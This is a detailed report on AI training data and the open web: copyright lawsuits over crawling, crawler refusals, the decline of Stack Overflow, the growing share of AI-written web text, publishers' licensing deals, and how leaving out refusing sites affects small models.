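In the case closest to the open web, *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in New York over 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked the judge to rule on fair use without a trial, but he had not done so as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

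OpenAI argues that pretraining on the articles was transformative. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in a sample of 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This is evidence about whether ChatGPT replaces the newspaper for its readers, but it is much weaker evidence about Chhabria's theory of market harm, since a model can compete with a newspaper without repeating its sentences. Several of the outside briefs attack that theory. The US government supports the defendants, arguing that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

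The publishers answer that neither training nor live retrieval is fair use and deny having given an implied licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). A refusal could matter to the licence question in American law. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada held that an author who knew how to keep Google from showing stored copies of his pages, and chose not to, had impliedly licensed them. A site that has banned GPTBot since August 2023 is in a far better position to resist an implied-licence argument than one that posted no refusal. The ban does not help against a fair use defence, because fair use needs no permission.

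Ziff Davis, which owns several technology sites, claimed that OpenAI illegally circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A login or a network-level block is closer to an access control, so site owners who want protection under this part of the law have a reason to use one.

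Some sites rely on contract instead. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping the site in breach of its user agreement, and in October 2025 it sued Perplexity and several scraping firms for taking its posts from Google's results. Earlier rulings are discouraging for sites that anyone can read. In 2024 one federal judge held that Meta's terms did not stop a firm from scraping public pages while logged out, and another held that copyright law displaced most of X's contract claims against the same firm. Both decisions give sites a reason to require a login, because a visitor who signs in has at least agreed to the site's terms.

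### How much refused text is still in use

Fan and colleagues removed 8% of the tokens from their copy of FineWeb-Edu, but the standard release still contains all of them. Refusing has so far not kept those pages out of the training data of anyone who uses that release without filtering it.

The gap depends on when a site refused and how quickly its text becomes outdated. Suppose the cycling forum held 9 million tokens when its owner banned the crawlers in January 2026, and members write another million during the year. The ban covers all 10 million, but up to 9 million may already be in archives that developers can go on using. Advice on hub gears from 2015 is nearly as useful to a model as advice from 2026, so the developers have lost very little. A newspaper that refused at the same time also has old articles in the archives, but a developer who wants a model to know about this year's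 events has to get this year's articles from another site, buy them, or do without.

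## Are people posting less in public?

The supply of public text also shrinks if people stop writing it. People who worry about this often combine three claims that could each be true without the others: that people write less in public, that their writing has moved to closed places, and that AI writes more of what is still public.

Programmers have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, the largest public question-and-answer site for software, and ChatGPT caused at least part of the decline. Reddit has had no similar collapse. The evidence that people have moved their writing to closed places other than chatbots is mostly anecdotal. AI's share of public text has clearly grown, and between a tenth and a third of English-language pages now contain AI-written or AI-edited text.

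### The fall at Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives yearly counts from the Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the highest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 (ChatGPT launched on 30 November) | 1,336,266 |
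| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), compared with about 207,000 in March 2014, its busiest month.

The Data Explorer leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper. Figures for recent months are uncertain. PPC Land's query in August 2026 showed 1,076 questions for June, while KIberblick's in October showed 1,705. Deletions can't explain the difference because they would lower the later count, but the downward trend holds with either figure.

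These counts don't measure how many people read the site. A Stack Overflow executive, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argued that reports of its demise mistake "a change in how people access knowledge" for the loss of that knowledge. That is a fair point about the existing archive, which is still available to readers and crawlers. But if the archive gains only a thousand questions a month, models will learn little from it about next year's software.

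### How much of the fall did ChatGPT cause?

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow each year was falling well before ChatGPT, by about 140,000 a year between 2016 and 2022. At that rate the site would have received about 910,000 questions in 2025, over eight times the actual number. The decline was faster after 2020, a busy pandemic year, and at that faster rate the 2025 total would have been about 560,000. By this rough estimate, the earlier decline accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the drop in yearly questions between 2022 and 2025. Neither projection is reliable, though, because a site that loses the people who answer questions may decline faster even without AI.

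A comparison with similar sites gives better evidence. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two are programming sites, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and China's Segmentfault, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two, Mathematics and Math Overflow, are about maths, which early ChatGPT handled badly. The estimate is the change at Stack Overflow relative to the change at the other sites, the same kind of comparison as in Zhao and Berman's study of newspapers.

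Posts (questions and answers) fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The effect grew during that time and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023. Over the same months, the raw total dropped from around 60,000 posts a week to 40,000. If ChatGPT reduced posts by 25%, the site would otherwise have had about 53,000 a week, so ChatGPT accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop in the weekly total.

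The true effect was probably larger than estimated, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs, and any effect on the comparison sites shrinks the estimate. The result held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues left out the Russian and Chinese sites. The evidence is stronger for questions and answers together than for questions alone, which fell by 10%, a drop only just distinguishable from chance.

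*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch et al., 2024) used a different statistical method and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks. The close agreement between the two methods is good evidence of a causal effect in the first months.

There is no equally good test for later years. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their analysis past May 2023 because capable models had by then reached Russia and China and improved at mathematics, leaving no unaffected sites for comparison. Most of the collapse came after that. The chatbot explanation still fits well, as the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

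Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, points to other events at Stack Overflow: a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes in its policy on AI content. The site also had a reputation for treating newcomers harshly. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. That reputation helps explain the slow decline before 2022, but not why the site fell behind the sites it was compared with within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

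### Which questions disappeared

Posts about the most widely used programming languages fell most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found large falls for Python and JavaScript, and falls were generally larger for languages with more code on the code-sharing site GitHub. ChatGPT had learned most about those languages, so it was a better substitute for asking people.

The early losses included good posts and experienced users. The votes that posts received barely changed. First-time users posted about 8% less relative to the comparison sites, people with one to a hundred earlier posts about 22% less, and those with more than a hundred about 15% less. Experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions, perhaps because fewer people were there to see their answers. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among new users. A later University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors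 found that people with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

The questions still asked on Stack Overflow became harder. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade the difficulty of 54,600 Python questions from 2020 to 2025. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT's release to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to more than half. Basic questions declined mainly on topics that the site already covered thoroughly.

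Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a shrinking total. Stack Overflow received 109,120 questions in November 2022, and if 15% were advanced, that is about 16,000. By December 2025 the monthly total was between 3,300 and 4,200, depending on the query, so even if 54% were advanced, there were only about 2,000. By this estimate, advanced questions have fallen by more than 85% and easy ones by about 99%. The estimate assumes that Python is typical of the whole site, but the fall is far too large for that to matter much.

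### Reddit, Wikipedia and other sites

*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT on posting on Reddit, whose forums cover a wide range of subjects. People go to Reddit partly for company, opinions and other people's experience, and a chatbot can supply these less easily than a fix for an error message.

Reddit reports that its users wrote 2.2 billion public posts and comments between July and December 2025. At that rate, they match in five days the 58 million posts that Stack Overflow collected from its launch to mid-2023, though a Reddit comment is often only a few words long. Reddit's all-time total has since reached 26 billion, with a billion added in a single quarter, according to CX Today's *Reddit Believes Human Conversation Wins in the AI Era*. The current rate is therefore well above the average over Reddit's two decades.

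It is harder to say whether public posting on Reddit has grown since 2022. Reddit's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2023 counts 4.4 billion items, including private messages and chats as well as posts and comments. The same total for the second half of 2025 is 6.1 billion, but private messages could account for all of the growth. Some public posts also come from bots and spammers. Moderators, staff or the posters themselves removed about 7% of posts and comments in late 2025. Reddit's figures rule out a collapse like Stack Overflow's, but they can't rule out a modest fall in how much people post publicly.

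PPC Land reports that human visits to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year while total traffic rose because of crawlers. This widely quoted fall doesn't show that people are editing less, though it may eventually lead to fewer editors, since most editors start as readers. Han and colleagues list Wikipedia among the platforms where researchers have documented declining "participation and user engagement", which could cover reading as well as writing.

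Programming is probably the subject most exposed to competition from chatbots, because they are good at it and programmers adopted them early. The Stack Overflow results are therefore a poor guide to the cycling forum. Its members may well ask a chatbot how to adjust a hub gear, but they probably won't use one to discuss last Sunday's ride.

### Has the writing moved to closed places?

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, developers began moving their conversations to chat services such as Discord and Telegram around 2020. That would help explain why Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT, and it would take text off the open web, since crawlers can't read a private Discord server. But this evidence is anecdotal, with no count of how many conversations moved. Writing that moves to newsletters is less certain to be lost to crawlers, because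 many newsletter writers also post their issues on a public page.

Reddit users exchanged 3.9 billion private messages and chats in the second half of 2025, nearly twice the number of public posts and comments. But this figure covers only one period, and people have always sent private messages, so it doesn't show that they used to say the same things in public.

*Coding Alone?* followed the same people on GitHub and found a weaker link over time between how much they produced and how much they took part in public exchange, such as reviewing and commenting on each other's work. A programmer can now produce more code without leaving as much public discussion behind. The study doesn't establish whether those discussions moved to private channels or stopped, and it gives reliance on AI as a plausible reason for the change.

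Some writers and artists may also keep their work off the web because they don't want AI companies to have it. The studies of Stack Overflow and its comparison sites did not test this. The artists surveyed for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* often wanted to block AI crawlers, perhaps so they could keep publishing their work online. Of the common explanations for the fall in public writing, only the switch to chatbots has causal evidence, which covers one site for about six months.

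### Questions that become a company's data

Competing AI developers can all train on a public thread about hub gears. Later readers also benefit from seeing its date and any comment warning that the advice doesn't apply to newer hubs.

If the cyclist asks a chatbot, the company that runs it receives the question and any follow-ups. A follow-up such as "I've done that and the yellow lines still don't meet" shows the company that the answer failed. Depending on its terms and the user's settings, the company may use the conversation to improve its models, but other developers can't crawl it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from the public domain to private owners, who gain an advantage over new competitors.

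The conversation also differs from the thread it replaces because the model, not an experienced mechanic, answers the cyclist's question. If the cyclist reports what finally worked, the company learns something useful. Otherwise, nobody writes down the mechanic's knowledge, and a developer can't recover it by buying chat logs.

### How much of the public web is AI-written?

Recent estimates of how much of the web is AI-written range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers chose different pages. All of them rely on detectors, programs that look for statistical signs of AI writing. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., Pew Research Center, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites from the same archive. *The Impact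 of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam et al., 2026) used the Wayback Machine to find new websites. The search-marketing firm Graphite looked only at articles (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

| Source | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
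| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages of any age | August 2026 | 33% |
| He and Govindan | English sites consisting mostly of AI-written prose | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | August 2022–May 2025 | 35% by the end |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists | Early 2025–March 2026 | About half |

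Shares are higher among new pages than across the whole web because the web still includes many pages from before ChatGPT. The best estimates for new pages range from about a third to a half, but each covers only a selected group of pages. Only 10–15% of the pages in Pew's samples had a publication date, and dated pages are more likely to be articles than, for example, shop listings.

"AI-written" is also a loose label. All the page counts except Graphite's include text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Graphite counted only articles it judged primarily AI-generated. In the other counts, a hairdresser who asks a chatbot to polish a description of the salon adds to the AI share, even though the facts are the hairdresser's own.

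Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text in tests on one benchmark. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, which were almost certainly written by humans. Suppose 240 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text. At those rates, the detector would flag 173 of the 240 and 34 of the other 760, or 207 in all. A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards from 207 to the true figure of 240. Visokay and colleagues make a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

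The correction depends on the detector's measured error rates. In languages other than English, the detector caught only 36% of AI text in tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages the tests did not cover. The 17% estimate for pages with no English is therefore much less certain than the 33% estimate for English-only pages. The tests also relied heavily on text from older models, so both estimates are too low if newer models are harder to detect.

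Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 33% are hard to reconcile, since both describe English pages in the same archive a month apart and both use a detector from the company Pangram. Pew did not correct for AI text that its detector missed. If the detector missed 28% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, the true share would be about 13%, still far below 33%. Pew also set its own threshold for flagging a page. It probably fed the detector menus and footers along with the main text, while Visokay and colleagues stripped these out and dropped very short pages. Pew's figure is best read as a minimum. According to Pew Research Center, its detector agreed with Pangram's commercial one on 96% of pages, but two detectors that label most pages human will agree most of the time anyway.

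He and Govindan reduce the errors by judging 15 pages from each site together. In tests, their method wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of AI-written ones. One false alarm was a site hosting the Bible, probably because language models can predict its text so easily. But the method excludes most sites, because only about 117,000 of the 1.3 million they sampled had enough English prose to classify. The 20.9% therefore does not represent the typical small site with a few pages.

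AI text is spreading unevenly. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the highest-ranked sites, such as Vimeo and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% of pages from the lowest-ranked, such as small-business and personal sites. It appeared on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before.

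Graphite, by contrast, found that the AI share of new articles had stopped rising. If half of all new pages were AI-written year after year, the AI share of the whole web would keep growing, but more slowly over time. Both results can be right if AI text has been spreading to pages that Graphite left out, such as shop pages and small companies' websites.

These percentages don't show that people are writing less. If people published 100 pages a month before ChatGPT and still do, and AI adds another 50, AI's share is a third even though human writing hasn't changed. A developer who wants human text would have as much as before, but would have to filter more to find it.

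The studies based on Common Crawl also miss most sites that ban CCBot, including many news publishers. If those sites use less AI than the rest, these studies overestimate how much of the web is AI-written, and each ban slightly raises the AI-written share of the pages still open to crawlers.

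## What do AI companies pay for content, and what do they get?

The largest reported licences pay a publisher or platform between $20 million and $60 million a year. Most sites whose text has trained AI models have received nothing. Early deals usually covered training, while newer ones more often pay for current articles that a chatbot can use to answer questions. Several companies have also set up ways to charge by the page or by the answer, but there is little public evidence of how much these have brought in.

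### What a licence can cover

Suppose a cycling magazine sells a licence to an AI company. The contract might cover the magazine's full archive or a live feed of new articles. It will also set out whether the company may use the text for training, for grounding or for display (showing readers a summary or extract, usually with a credit and a link).

Publishers can sell these rights separately, as the French newspaper *Le Monde* has done. Its March 2024 deal with OpenAI allows both training and summaries in ChatGPT, according to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, a running list of deals and lawsuits (Tobitt, 2026). Its May 2025 deal with Perplexity covers answers with links but excludes training.

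A licence can be exclusive, but the large news publishers have so far mostly licensed the same material to several AI companies. News Corp has deals with OpenAI and Meta, and the Associated Press (AP) has deals with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. The business publisher Informa expressly made its 2024 agreement with Microsoft non-exclusive. Exclusive licences therefore don't yet seem to have kept much text from other developers.

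Payment also takes several forms. People Inc., which publishes *People* and Investopedia, has what its chief innovation officer called a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal" with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Amazon pays the British newspaper group Reach according to use. Some publishers also receive technology. OpenAI gave the news site Axios funding for four local newsrooms, along with ChatGPT accounts for its staff. A deal's headline value may therefore differ from the cash paid.

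### The main deals

Most of the prices below come from press reports, because the companies seldom publish them. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported both News Corp figures.

| Buyer and seller | Date | Reported price | Term | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp | May 2024 | More than $250m in total | Five years | OpenAI's language models |
| Google and Reddit | February 2024 | About $60m a year | Not disclosed | Training |
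| Amazon and *The New York Times* | May 2025 | $20m–$25m a year | Multi-year | Training; summaries and extracts in Amazon products |
| Meta and News Corp | March 2026 | Up to $50m a year | At least three years | Archive; retrieval of new articles |
| Amazon and Reach | March 2026 | Not disclosed; varies with use | Not disclosed | Amazon's Nova model; Alexa's answers |
| OpenAI and the *Times of India*'s publisher | 2026 | About $5m a year | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
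| Anthropic and AP | November 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Live election results, with credit |
| Meta and Condé Nast | Reported November 2026 | Not disclosed | Multi-year | Not disclosed |
| Apple and AP | December 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | News for users of Siri AI |

If both reports are right, News Corp could be earning about $100 million a year from two AI companies. The *Times of India*'s publisher would earn about $5 million a year, and the Indian Express Group about $3 million. *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) lists a Belgian report that Google secretly agreed to pay the publisher Mediahuis €40 million. That figure is hard to compare with the others without knowing how long the deal lasts or what uses it covers.

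Company accounts provide firmer evidence that publishers have been paid. Informa told its investors that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million, followed by three annual payments. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. That figure includes income other than AI licences, so it is only an upper limit on what People Inc. earned from AI companies that quarter.

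### From training to live answers

Early deals often let AI companies train on publishers' articles. Axel Springer, the owner of Politico and *Bild*, allowed this in December 2023, as did *Le Monde* and Spain's Prisa Media in March 2024 and People Inc. (then Dotdash Meredith) in May 2024. All four also let ChatGPT summarise their articles. When *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* announced deals in 2025, they described summaries, extracts and links in ChatGPT but did not mention training.

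Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, also finds that training is becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Some deals still include it. Reach's content supports Amazon's Nova model, and Meta may use News Corp's archive in its AI tools as well as retrieve new articles. Public descriptions of the deals can also be vague or inconsistent. Davies writes that Meta's deals of December 2025 would bring publishers' content into its language model Llama, whereas Tobitt writes that they would add real-time content to Meta's assistant.

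The shift makes sense for buyers. Developers can often get old articles for free from Common Crawl's archive, but a chatbot that reports last night's football score needs a fresh source every day. A licence can also cover paywalled articles, as Axel Springer's does for ChatGPT.

Anthropic's first licence with a news publisher fits this explanation. Citing Adweek, IT之家's *被网站“断粮”,Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) describes an agreement for Claude to show AP's results live on the night of the US midterm elections. Anthropic had previously turned down such deals because it considered crawling publishers' pages fair use. In *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, Ehsan (2026) asks whether the deal is a one-off or the start of larger spending. The reported deal gives publishers little reason to expect payment for training, since Anthropic paid for election results, which lose most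 of their value within days.

Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawlers to get the company to negotiate, and Claude struggled with questions about recent events as a result. Blocking may have helped create demand for a licence, but the report doesn't link AP's deal to a block. Meta has a similar need for news content. Davies notes that as its assistant Muse reaches new countries, users there ask about local news, sport and politics, and Meta has so far responded by paying publishers.

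In December 2025 Google began a pilot with *The Guardian*, *Der Spiegel*, *The Washington Post* and others that is believed to include cash payments, though Google does not call them licences. The publishers test features such as AI-written article overviews in Google News. Tobitt compares the pilot with News Showcase, an earlier scheme through which Google paid publishers at least $1 billion and which many in the industry saw as a way to win goodwill. Payments made to win goodwill are weak evidence of what the text is worth to a model.

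### Charging by the page or by the answer

Negotiating a contract with an AI company makes sense for a large publisher like News Corp but not for a small site like a cycling forum. Several newer schemes try to sell small sites' pages without a separate negotiation for each site.

Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, in private beta since July 2025, lets a site allow, block or charge each AI crawler it identifies. If the forum sets a price, a crawler that requests the hub-gear thread receives a 402 "Payment Required" response instead of the page. It gets the thread only if its operator agrees to pay, and Cloudflare processes the payment.

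A year after the launch, Cloudflare began moving towards Pay Per Use, under which a publisher earns money when its content appears in an answer. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare made the change because it considers the number of fetches a poor guide to value. A crawler might fetch the hub-gear thread once and use it in a thousand answers, or fetch it weekly and never use it. Cloudflare describes Pay Per Use as an experiment with two small AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Cloudflare has not shown that large developers will pay by either method, and a price per answer would earn publishers nothing from a company that only wants their content for training.

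Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a more open approach, launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Yahoo, People Inc. and other web companies. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. The file can't collect payment, so sites depend on developers who agree to pay or on a delivery network that turns away those who don't. At launch, no large AI developer had agreed to pay through RSL.

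Technology companies also run their own marketplaces. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace pays publishers according to use, and its first buyer is Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. The journalism magazine CJR names AP, USA Today Co. and People Inc. as launch partners. In 2025, Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers in its Comet Plus subscription, though the amount they have received may differ. Each publisher's share depends on how often people visit its pages in Perplexity's Comet browser, how often the pages appear in search results there, and how often Perplexity's AI agent uses them to complete a task.

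Prorata, a start-up that runs the AI search engine Gist, promises publishers half the revenue from answers that use their work. More than 500 publications had joined by June 2025. Gist is a small product, though, so publishers may still receive very little.

In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers when AI search uses their content (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Payments depend on how a product uses the text and whether it credits the publisher, so an article that only helped to check a fact may earn less (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo's decision shows that at least one buyer will accept collective terms for search, but not whether a developer would buy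 training data this way.

Buyers and sellers have yet to agree on what the price should be for, although Steve Hasker, the head of Thomson Reuters, told the *Financial Times* in March 2024 that a market price seemed to be evolving. Some buyers pay for unlimited access, while others pay per crawl, pay per answer or share revenue. Most of the amounts are secret.

### The permission Meta tried to write into its terms

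In October 2026, Meta tried to get access to many of the same sites without paying, through the new commercial terms that publishers fought. *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026) reproduces the clause.

Under the original wording, a business would have authorised Meta to crawl any page "associated with your products or services" and to collect updates periodically. Meta could then have used the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of" its products. The clause also covered pages made available through the use of Meta's services, whether by the business or by other users. Read literally, that could include a page someone else had linked to on Facebook. The clause did not explain how a business could give permission for a site it doesn't own.

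Meta said the clause concerned product details on shopping sites, and its spokesperson Andy Stone called reports that the clause would let Meta scrape news sites "false". The wording fits the publishers' reading better, because it didn't limit crawling to shops or product pages, and a newspaper's product is its journalism. The clause would also have let Meta create "test credentials" for its crawlers, which might have let them past a login. A business that objected would have had to stop using Meta's business products.

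Meta removed the word "train" from the terms and postponed them, then paused them indefinitely on 5 November, so they have never taken effect. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, reports that courts in Norway and Brazil had issued preliminary orders against the terms, and that the UK's competition regulator had opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position.

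Meta's older terms still apply while its updated business and advertising terms are paused. Its 2024 commercial terms contain no crawling clause, but its current advertising terms let it crawl advertisers' sites, including for training, according to *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026). A newspaper that buys advertisements on Facebook may therefore already have given away a right that News Corp sold to Meta for up to $50 million a year.

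### What would the whole web cost?

The best-known price for AI training data comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before lawyers' fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement released it from claims about its past conduct but did not license it to train on the books in future.

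A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so $3,000 a book is 2.4 cents a token. At that rate, FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens would cost $360 billion.

This isn't a market price, because the payment settled claims over pirated copies and the judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use. US copyright law lets courts award $750 to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, and Anthropic paid to avoid that risk. Few people would value a forum reply or a plumber's opening hours as highly per token as a published book, either.

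Reddit's deal with Google is a better guide to what a willing buyer pays. Google reportedly pays $60 million for a year's access. If Reddit's 26 billion posts and comments average 40 tokens each, they total about a trillion tokens, and the rate is about 0.006 cents a token. The average length is a guess, and at 80 tokens the rate would be half as high.

Chowdhury's proposal for a file of access terms includes a much lower price of $0.002 for each page fetched for training. This price is only an example, and no one has paid it. If a page has 1,000 tokens, the three rates compare as follows, with the 10-million-token cycling forum as the small seller.

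| Rate | Per million tokens | Cycling forum | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' settlement | $24,000 | $240,000 | $360 billion |
| Reddit and Google | $60 a year | $600 a year | $900 million a year |
| Sample price per page | $2 | $20 | $30 million |

The highest total is 12,000 times the lowest, so the cost of buying the web's text depends almost entirely on the rate. At the settlement's rate, even one per cent of FineWeb would cost $3.6 billion. If courts required that rate for ordinary pages, developers would have to train on far less text or get the law changed. At rates closer to Reddit's, the largest companies could afford the text itself.

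Finding and paying the owners would be harder. If arranging a contract for each of the Dolma corpus's 45.2 million domains cost only $100, the total would be about $4.5 billion, five times the annual price of the text at Reddit's rate. Many owners would be impossible to trace, and some of the text on their sites belongs to other people. These obstacles are a good argument for collective licences and standard prices, which replace millions of negotiations with one. They also help explain why companies have so far bought from a few large sellers and not paid for the rest of the web.

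### Who receives the money

OpenAI appears to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies*. Google signs a few more, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. David Buttle, who advises publishers, told the institute that publishers are fragmented and face "a handful of players with endless resources". A small publisher negotiating alone has little leverage, since a chatbot can use another site instead.

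Some payments are small. Adweek reported in 2024 that Google was paying a handful of independent publishers a five-figure sum each year to test an AI platform. They had to produce a set number of stories and send Google feedback, so this was closer to paid work than to a licence. Future, a larger publisher that owns the technology site Tom's Guide, described its OpenAI deal as "not financially material".

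Trade associations are trying to get small publishers better terms by negotiating for many of them at once. The News/Media Alliance has negotiated deals that its members can opt into with Prorata and with Bria, an image-generation company. Bria's payments will depend on how often its business customers use each publisher's content, so members can't know in advance what they will earn.

A payment to a publisher may never reach the people who wrote the articles. *AI firms are paying millions for journalism* (Leidig and Hyde) contrasts the sums in the headline deals with the finances of reporters, many of whom remain short of money. Google pays Reddit for posts that unpaid users write and forums that unpaid moderators look after. The authors' settlement is unusual because much of the money goes to writers, though many have to share their $3,000 with a publisher.

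If Google paid the cycling forum at Reddit's rate, the owner would receive about $600 a year and might reasonably spend it on the server. If the owner instead split it equally among 300 regular members, each would get $2, including the mechanic who wrote most of the advice on hub gears.

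## What do models lose when refusing sites are left out?

Small models trained without the sites that refuse AI crawlers score about as well on general-knowledge tests as those trained with them, and may do slightly worse in medicine. Large models could lose more, but nobody appears to have run the same test on one. Refusals have also changed the mix of text that crawlers may collect, because reputable news sites refuse far more often than misinformation sites. No published study appears to have measured whether this change has affected chatbots' answers.

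### Training with and without the refusing sites

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test, measuring the "data compliance gap", the difference in performance between a model trained on a whole corpus and one trained only on data from sites that have not refused crawlers. They compared models trained on the complete FineWeb-Edu with models trained on a version that left out sites refusing AI crawlers as of January 2025, which made it 8% smaller.

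Filtering hardly changed the mix of subjects. News, science and technology made up slightly less of the filtered version, and personal blogs slightly more.

The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each version, keeping everything else the same. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered version to simulate a future in which every newspaper refuses. This removed about 4% of the remaining tokens.

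| Training text | Average of ten general tests | MMLU (academic subjects) | WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) | Questions on *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of FineWeb-Edu | 42.5% | 32.0% | 52.2% | 28.9% |
| Without refusing sites | 42.8% | 32.0% | 57.5% | 27.5% |
| Without refusing sites or news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% | 55.2% | 27.3% |

The filtered model's average is slightly higher, but without WinoGrande the unfiltered model would lead by 0.3 points. Both differences are too small to mean much, which supports the team's conclusion that the gap in general knowledge is close to zero.

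Many of the tests were too hard for models of this size, though, so the models had little of the tested knowledge to lose. Guessing scores about 50% on WinoGrande, which offers two answers per question, and 25% on MMLU, which offers four. All three models scored about 32% on MMLU.

In another set of tests, the filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common on the science and medical sites that refuse crawlers, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims.

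Removing every news publisher made almost no further difference, partly because other sites repeat what newspapers print. The share of documents containing a long passage that also appears on the *New York Times* site fell only from 0.354% to 0.267% after filtering. Blogs that had not refused AI crawlers had reposted some of the newspaper's articles.

### The loss in medicine

To study particular subjects, the team took the filtered model partway through training and added some refused text back for the rest. They tried this with text from ten news sites, nine medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network, and six maths and science sites.

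Only the medical text gave a consistent gain. In a training run of 1.7 trillion tokens, it raised the score on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score did not improve.

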